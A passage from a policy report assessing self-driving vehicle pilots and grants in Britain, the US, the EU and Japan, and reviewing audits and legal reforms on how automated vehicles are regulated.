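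That study will leave out grants from the first seven years. The department's description also mentions no comparison with unsuccessful applicants, although its general guidance favours comparison groups where feasible. Zero-emission lorries, which belong to the same portfolio, are evaluated more closely, with a separate technical evaluation that has six annual reports and a third study that tracks results against a baseline.

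Self-driving projects are hard to evaluate because many are small and any benefits may take years to appear. But Britain has evaluated other vehicle research. The Department for Business and Trade's *Advanced Propulsion Centre impact evaluation*, the latest in a series of independent evaluations of a car research fund, covers ten years of grants.

Supporters of British funding often cite forecasts instead of results. Gallego's *Exploring commercialisation opportunities for Connected Automated Mobility* cites a benefit of £66 billion a year to the British economy by 2040. The figure comes from the motor industry's trade association, and Innovate UK, which awards the grants, paid for the report. More than half of the benefit, £35 billion, consists of shorter journeys and other gains for private road users. Even if the forecast proves right, it cannot show how much of the benefit Britain would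 lose if it let other countries pay for the development.

### Eight American demonstrations

In September 2019 the US transport department chose eight projects from 73 applications and divided about $60 million almost equally among them, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Announces Recipients of $60M in ADS Grants*. Most were closer to research than to public transport, as the US Department of Transportation's *ADS Demonstration Grants* shows:

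- Ohio tested trucks that follow one another closely on rural roads, and gathered data from cars in poor visibility.
- Pennsylvania identified 19 common layouts of roadworks and tested how a car might get through them.
- The University of Iowa drove volunteers round a 47-mile rural loop, partly unpaved, and measured their anxiety.
- Another team developed software for rural roads without detailed maps or clear markings.
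- Two Virginia Tech projects covered dealings with emergency crews and the use of self-driving trucks by haulage companies.
- Contra Costa County in California planned a shuttle for a retirement community, another for hospital patients, and equipment for a stretch of motorway.
- Detroit planned a shuttle for older and disabled residents.

Detroit's service, Accessibili-D, ran from June 2024 to 30 June 2025 with three vehicles, two of which could carry wheelchairs. It was free and served 128 stops across 11 square miles. A safety operator was always behind the wheel.

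The City of Detroit's *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial* (2025) reports more than 4,000 rides, an average wait of ten minutes and a rating of 5.0 stars from over 700 reviews. The city called the pilot "highly successful". But only 150 of the more than 600 people enrolled took a ride, so the reviews came from a small group, many of whom must have answered several times. The 450 or so who never rode had no chance to explain why.

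The pilot's three vehicles gave 4,000 rides in a year, or about 11 a day. The city's contract for the pilot was worth $2.4 million, or roughly $600 a ride. That is a harsh measure of value because a first trial has costs that a permanent service would not repeat, but the city's announcement includes no other.

ClickOnDetroit's *Popular Detroit shuttle service for seniors, residents with disabilities to end* (2025) reported that riders relied on the shuttle for essential trips and worried about losing it. A year of funding had created a need that the city then had to meet in another way. The city said it would seek a long-term contract to bring the shuttles back late in 2025, and it arranged for its ordinary paratransit service to carry disabled riders in the meantime.

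### A European trial and a Japanese service

The European Union awarded €300 million to research on connected and automated driving under its previous research programme and is spending another €500 million under the present one, according to CORDIS's *Building European capacity for connected, cooperative and automated mobility*. Volkswagen led one of the largest projects, L3Pilot, from 2017 to 2021, with about €36 million of EU money. Its road tests involved about 70 cars and 750 participants, mostly with Level 3 systems.

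Unlike most pilots, L3Pilot had a baseline. The cars also drove with the system switched off, so researchers could compare speeds, following distances and other behaviour in the two conditions. This comparison can show how automation changes driving on a given road, but not whether the grant was necessary, since carmakers were already developing these systems. L3Pilot never offered a public service, and a second EU project, Hi-Drive, continued the work.

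Each project chose its own measures, so the results are hard to combine. *Developing EU-CEM* (Harrison, Aittoniemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common evaluation method for European trials, but evidence remains limited while so few vehicles are in large-scale use. The external evaluation of the EU partnership recommended more money for large demonstrations and a stronger business case for automated driving.

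Japan set a more demanding target. In 2021 its economy and transport ministries began a programme called RoAD to the L4, and the government later aimed for driverless services in about 50 places by March 2026. Trials that do not lead to a service do not count towards this target.

The carts at Eiheiji, which received the country's first Level 4 permission, came out of this effort. They need no supervisor on board, and one person in a control room can watch three at a time. In October 2023 a cart struck an unattended bicycle, and the service stopped until March 2024. Unlike the British buses, the carts run without onboard staff, largely because they travel slowly along a former railway line. The MultiCAV researchers had similarly suggested that unstaffed buses might first run on roads reserved for them.

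| Pilot | Vehicles | Staff on board | What was measured | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVForth, Scotland | 5 buses | Safety driver and a second employee | Passenger numbers | Service ended; operator left the field |
| MultiCAV, England | Electric minibuses | Safety operator | Views of passengers, local workers, operators and partners | Demonstration ended in 2023 |
| Accessibili-D, Detroit | 3 shuttles | Safety operator | Rides, waits, ratings and trip purposes | Service ended; city planned a new contract |
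| L3Pilot, Europe | About 70 cars | Person in the driver's seat | Driving with the system on and off, and users' reactions | A second research project |
| Eiheiji, Japan | Up to 3 carts per supervisor | None required | Whether the carts could run safely without a driver | Service resumed after the 2023 collision |

### From pilot to rule

Japan's Eiheiji pilot comes closest to showing that a pilot can change the law. Its carts were already running under remote supervision when parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2022, and the amendment created a permission for that kind of operation. The carts gave legislators a working example, but Japan had many other trials, so the order of events does not prove that the carts caused the change.

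British claims that pilots influenced legislation are harder to assess. Connected Places Catapult, a publicly backed innovation body that has taken part in 20 self-driving programmes, says its experts "helped inform" the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but it does not name a clause that a trial changed. The Act also drew heavily on a four-year review by the law reform commissions, which consulted widely and might have reached the same proposals without the pilots.

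The US Department of Transportation said in *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Announces Automated Driving System Demonstration Grant Winners* (2019) that the American grants would gather "significant safety data to inform rulemaking". NHTSA did not begin work on a performance standard until March 2026, six and a half years later. The department's page for the programme links to data portals for four of the eight projects (one portal is still in development) and to software code for two more. For the Detroit and Contra Costa County projects, the two that set out to carry passengers, it links only to each project's website.

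FABULOS, a European project that tested automated shuttle fleets, concluded that cities needed more harmonized EU rules before they could run such services, according to a collection of project lessons by Connected Automated Driving. The non-binding declaration that 18 countries signed in June 2026 addresses the same need, so the conclusion was probably sound but had little effect for years.

Agencies do not always analyse the results of the pilots they fund. By September 2025, 31 of the 59 SMART projects chosen in the first year had ended, and 15 had submitted a final report, but the US Department of Transportation had not analysed their findings. Officials told GAO that they had concentrated on awarding grants. The department's *2022 Program Report Advanced Transportation and Congestion Management Technologies Deployment (ATCMTD) Program* (2024), which covered 58 grants from an older programme,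 similarly had findings from only one completed project.

A pilot is more likely to lead to changes when a decision already depends on its results. Nashville used a SMART grant to install laser sensors at junctions, then used the data to retime traffic lights and add warning signals for pedestrians. City officials, who were evaluating their own project, reported less speeding and fewer near misses. The project involved no self-driving vehicles, but the officials knew beforehand which decisions they would use the data for.

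### Passengers whom companies leave out

Critics of these programmes say that grants pay for demonstrations that end when the funding runs out. CAVForth, Accessibili-D and Detroit's other shuttle, The Connect, all fit that description. The Connect returned in July 2025 because Michigan's transport department provided $1.67 million, according to the City of Detroit's *City, partners announce July 7 return of "The Connect" AV Shuttle* (2025).

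Defenders of public funding reply that private companies go where rides are profitable, which leaves out villages, many disabled people and most bus passengers. This is a good argument, because robotaxi companies have concentrated on large cities and probably none would have paid to study unpaved roads in Iowa. A service for disabled people may also deserve a permanent subsidy, as ordinary paratransit does, so its failure to survive without one is weak evidence against it.

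The argument is weaker as a reason to automate these services now. While every shuttle has a safety operator, a city employs as many people as it would for ordinary minibuses and also pays for the software. It saves money only once it removes the operator, but the passengers who justify the subsidy are often those who most need a person on board. Detroit's operators helped riders as well as supervising the vehicle. The MultiCAV researchers thought that unstaffed buses would need a reliable substitute for the help drivers now give to wheelchair users. A pilot aimed at disabled passengers should therefore test that substitute, since few passenger ratings of a staffed shuttle can show whether it would work.

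### Funding decisions in 2025 and 2026

The US government has largely closed SMART. In March 2025 the transport department began checking awards without signed agreements against the new administration's priorities. Those awards included 42 grants, worth $139 million, that it had announced the previous December. By February 2026 it had approved 36 of the grants, cancelled one and was still reviewing five. Congress then moved $204.9 million of the programme's unspent money to other purposes, and the department will make no more awards.

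Congress withdrew the programme's money before most projects had finished, so it could not have known whether they were working. The withdrawal affected self-driving vehicles less than the programme's name might suggest, because only $3.9 million of the $289 million in announced awards went to the two projects whose main technology was "coordinated automation". GAO recommended that the department make a plan to collect and share the lessons, and the department agreed.

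Britain is still funding connected and automated mobility through its CAM Pathfinder programme, which is worth £150 million and began with studies of whether early commercial services are feasible, according to Computer Weekly's *Partners revealed in UK's £3.7bn connected and automated mobility sector drive*. Projects must show that their technology can make industries safer and more sustainable, inclusive and productive, which is so many aims that almost any project could claim a success.

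The Department for Transport is preparing a new monitoring study for grants made between 2026 and 2029. It commissioned the last one in late 2023, when some of the funded programmes had already begun. This time it could record applicants' plans before they learn whether they have won, and monitor the programmes for longer. The Enterprise Research Centre's *Identifying the longer term impacts of Innovate UK collaborative R&D grants* (2025) followed 16 other British research grants for three to eight years after they ended. On that timetable, a self-driving service whose grant ended in March 2025 would be due for follow-up between 2028 and 2033.

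## Audits, official reviews and surveys of regulators

GAO's *Automated Vehicles* (2017) found that the US transport department had no plan setting priorities or deadlines for its work on self-driving vehicles. By then the department had published guidance for companies, started several research programmes and set up a weekly executive meeting on the subject. KPMG's index marked countries down for spreading responsibility over many bodies, but the lack of a plan was a problem within a single department.

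### The missing federal plan

GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the Department of Transportation's documents with ordinary planning standards, which call for goals, milestones and measures of progress. NHTSA promised "national leadership" on automated vehicles in its strategic plan but didn't explain what that meant. The Federal Highway Administration's plan for pedestrians and cyclists left out automation, although department officials thought self-driving vehicles could pose a particular risk to both groups.

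In a 2016 policy, NHTSA invited companies to send it a letter covering 15 safety topics. Seven of the ten companies and industry groups that GAO interviewed wanted more detail about the letter, and a few said the uncertainty affected their planning. NHTSA had received no letters when it replaced the policy a year later.

GAO also interviewed seven governmental bodies, six academics and four safety organizations, for 27 interviews in all, and warned that the answers do not represent everyone in the field. Its main finding does not depend on the interviews, because the gaps are visible in the department's own documents. But GAO was judging the department's management, and it did not show that the missing plan had made any road more dangerous.

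U.S. DOT accepted GAO's recommendation to write a comprehensive plan but thought it too early to publish one. It released its *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* in January 2021, partly in response to GAO. The plan's goals were to promote collaboration and transparency, modernize regulation and prepare the transport system. GAO was not satisfied, and noted in its recommendation tracker in February 2025 that the department had produced several plans, but without priorities or milestones.

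The recommendation was still open in June 2026, when GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) brought it to the transport secretary's personal attention. It was one of 22 priority items among the 204 recommendations that the department had not carried out. The department published its national strategy for automated vehicles that September. To close the recommendation, it would also have to set milestones and measure its progress towards the strategy's four objectives.

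### Staff and expertise

In 2017, officials told GAO that the department had to compete with high-paying technology firms for new staff. Some other interviewees doubted that NHTSA had the resources to oversee automated vehicles, partly because people who understand both software and cars are hard to find.

GAO's *Automated Technologies* (2020) examined whether the US Department of Transportation had the skills to oversee automated aircraft, trains and road vehicles. The department surveyed its staff in 2016 and 2020 and found gaps, including in regulatory expertise. It did not survey the data analysts and cybersecurity specialists whose skills matter for overseeing automation. According to FreightWaves' *DOT may not be ready to take on automation safety*, the only cybersecurity staff it surveyed were those who protect its own networks. The department therefore could not tell whether it had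 enough people to judge how easily someone could hack a vehicle.

More than five years after GAO's 2020 audit, all four of its recommendations on skills remained open. In January 2026 the department told GAO that it had not yet assessed the skills gaps. It planned to do so once it had a dedicated workforce planner, but gave no date for either step. FreightWaves had reported that nearly a third of NHTSA's engineers would be eligible to retire within five years of the audit. That period has now ended without the assessment, though many of those engineers may have stayed.

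DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the transport department's inspector general, found that NHTSA's defect investigators did not consistently follow their own procedures for escalating a safety issue. The auditors sampled investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that NHTSA routinely finished them late, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*. Most of these cases probably involved ordinary cars, but the same office investigates robotaxis.

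NHTSA fully accepted 10 of the inspector general's 12 recommendations and partly accepted another. The results have had little recent outside review. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) reports 22 audits from October 2025 to March 2026, none specifically about NHTSA.

Staff numbers are a poor measure of an agency's skills. CBT News reported that NHTSA had about 675 employees in 2023 and about 800 before it cut jobs in early 2025, but an agency can grow that much without hiring anyone who can evaluate a safety case. NHTSA's Office of Automation Safety may well have such people, but audits of the whole department do not show how many.

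### Britain's Law Commissions

Britain reviewed its institutions before it had a large robotaxi industry. The government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to examine the law on automated vehicles. They held three consultations from 2018 and published their joint report, *Automated Vehicles*, in January 2022.

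The commissions began with a gap in type approval. After an authority has approved a self-driving car's design, any software update can change how the car behaves. In their first consultation, the commissions proposed a new safety assurance scheme and asked whether the agency that authorized a system should also be responsible for it on the road.

An agency that both approves self-driving vehicles and investigates their crashes can use what it learns when it considers the next application, but, like Singapore's authority, it has to judge its own earlier approvals. A separate agency would avoid that conflict but would have to build much of the same expertise.

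In the final report, the commissions treated authorization and "in-use" regulation as two functions and left the government to decide which organization should perform each. They wanted the in-use regulator to compare automated vehicles with human drivers and to have sanctions milder than withdrawing an authorization.

In their second consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed a single national operator licence for self-driving passenger services. By 2022 they thought there was too little experience to design a permanent system, so they recommended temporary permits that would need the consent of local licensing authorities.

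Parliament largely followed this design in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which gives the transport secretary both safety functions. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization and impose financial penalties. The full system was not yet in force at the end of 2026, so there was no record of how well one office handles both functions.

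### Australia's national law

Australia divides authority much as the United States does. The Commonwealth government sets standards for vehicles entering the market, while the states and territories license drivers and write the road rules. The National Transport Commission, which develops transport law for these governments, has been working on a national system for automated vehicles.

Ministers had three broad options for regulating vehicles already on the road. They could leave the job to each state, ask every state to pass the same law, or have the Commonwealth Parliament legislate for the whole country. Under the second option, some states might not take part. Western Australia and the Northern Territory, for example, never adopted the national law on heavy vehicles.

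In 2022 Australian ministers chose to regulate automated vehicles through a Commonwealth law, the National Transport Commission reports. The commission said its aim was national consistency. It also wanted a new national regulator to make sure companies dealt with safety risks after their vehicles entered service, according to Collie in CarExpert. *The regulatory framework for automated vehicles in Australia* (National Transport Commission, 2022) contains the final recommendations on what the law should cover.

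The new regulator would share authority with other agencies. Under the National Transport Commission's plan, as it describes it, Commonwealth officials would still check vehicles before they are first supplied in Australia, using existing legislation with new safety criteria. States and territories would amend their own laws to fit the national one. Australia is therefore trying to replace state-by-state permission with one set of safety duties, while keeping several agencies involved.

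The reform has been slow. ECD Online's *Coming soon* (2018) reported that the commission's chief executive expected a national law by 2020 on who is in control of an automated vehicle. Regulators later promised rules by 2026. The commission and the federal transport department consulted on the whole framework from April to June 2024, but the Commonwealth was still developing the safety law in September 2026. Until it passes, companies need permission case by case, according to the law firm Astris Law. A country that waits for a single national law may keep the patchwork for years longer than it expected.

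### What 93% of chief executives wanted

The most quoted survey on this subject is by the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents American self-driving companies. Ahsan and colleagues cite it for the claim that more than 93% of the industry's chief executives consider a federal policy framework the most important step towards safe deployment.

That wording is probably too broad. ITS Digest's *AV Industry Passes 145 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that AVIA interviewed chief executives of its member companies about federal policy action for its own report. If AVIA asked only what the federal government should do, none of them could have answered that states should agree on common rules.

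Neither account gives the number of people interviewed, but it must have been small, because AVIA had just over 20 members in January 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *AVIA Publishes Federal Policy Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). If one executive from each company could answer and the true figure was between 93% and 94%, either 14 out of 15 or 15 out of 16 executives agreed. One more disagreeing would have lowered the figure to about 87%.

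The survey's sponsor, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, also had an interest in the answer. In February 2026 it asked a Senate committee to use that year's transport bill to advance a federal framework. An association's survey is good evidence of what its members want, and near-unanimity among rival companies is informative. But the survey does not establish that state rules have made anyone less safe, since the executives were stating a preference and stood to gain from the change.

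The term "federal framework" also covers several different requests. AVIA's proposal includes a national test of driving skills and a national crash database, which would add federal duties. In a March 2025 letter, carmakers, AVIA and other groups went further and asked for NHTSA to be the sole regulator of self-driving hardware, software and operation, according to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025). They blamed inconsistent rules on "multiple agencies and state regulatory regimes", which are two separate complaints that each need their own evidence.

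### Interviews with officials and companies

Interviews can distinguish these complaints better than a single percentage can. For the District of Columbia's transport department, Buckley and colleagues interviewed public bodies in Arizona, California, Maryland, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia in September and October 2024. They also interviewed Volkswagen, Uber, Nuro and two anonymous companies.

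The officials demanded detailed operating data but said they struggled to get useful information from it. That is mainly a problem of skill and badly designed reports, and merging agencies would not solve it. Officials also wanted to learn from one another. Those in Virginia, which had no formal rules, hoped to match neighbouring jurisdictions, including the District.

The companies cared most about whether rules were predictable. They said this mattered in both heavily regulated California and lightly regulated Texas, because entering a new market costs so much that a later rule change could ruin the investment. They also preferred places with fewer reporting duties, and none would commit to reporting more than the law required. Most had little concern about the District's many separate police forces, which is limited but direct evidence that having many agencies does not necessarily deter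 a company.

These interviews have limits. Buckley and colleagues report themes but seldom say how many interviewees held a view. Arizona's answers came from its Commerce Authority, whose job is to attract business, and Virginia's came from a regional transport authority in Richmond. The companies had all shown some interest in operating in the District, so they had a reason to sound cooperative.

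The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators represents state officials. According to Buckley and colleagues, its 2024 guidelines recommend that each state name a lead agency for automated vehicles and form a committee with the other bodies involved. Companies would then know which agency to contact, while the police and the transport department would keep their own powers.

Good recent polling on which level of government should regulate self-driving cars seems to be lacking, so public opinion adds little here. Road-safety polls usually cover other topics, such as one reported by AI Online in which 83% of respondents worried about sharing the road with large trucks. A person may want stricter safety rules without having a view on whether Congress, a state or a city should write them. A useful poll would include those choices and a description of what each body does now.

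### Agencies, rules or skills

Each of the three complaints calls for a different remedy.

| Complaint | Main evidence | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Too many agencies | The industry's letter of March 2025 | A lead agency, or a merger |
| Conflicting rules | Companies' demand for predictable rules, and differences between state laws | Common forms and definitions, or preemption |
| Too little skill and staff | Audits by GAO and the inspector general, and officials' trouble with data | Hiring, training and money |

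The complaint about skills has the best support, because it comes partly from auditors who could see the department's records and had no commercial interest. But GAO showed only that the department had failed to measure its expertise, not that it lacked expertise. The federal audits also provide no evidence about state motor-vehicle departments. Ahsan and colleagues expect that North Carolina would need knowledge of safety engineering, simulation and cybersecurity if it moved from its current light rules to closer oversight.

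The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable, but companies can comply with many of these rules at once. Pennsylvania requires a crash report within six hours, NHTSA requires one within five days for more serious crashes, and Washington State requires an annual report by 1 February. A company can meet all three deadlines if it pays for the extra paperwork, and a shared form would remove much of that cost. Preemption is a better remedy where one state's rule bans a vehicle or service that another state allows, as New York's requirement for a licensed driver does.

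The evidence that too many agencies are involved is the weakest. Washington has made its Department of Licensing the only state agency that may regulate automated vehicles. This should make it easier for a company to get an answer, but it does not make the department's staff better able to judge software.

Moving authority to NHTSA would settle many of the differences between states, but it would also give federal officials work that states now do. AVIA seems to recognize this, since it describes NHTSA as underfunded in its framework and asks Congress to give the agency more money. If Congress overrode the states without providing that money, companies would get uniform rules from a department that has not yet identified which skills it lacks.
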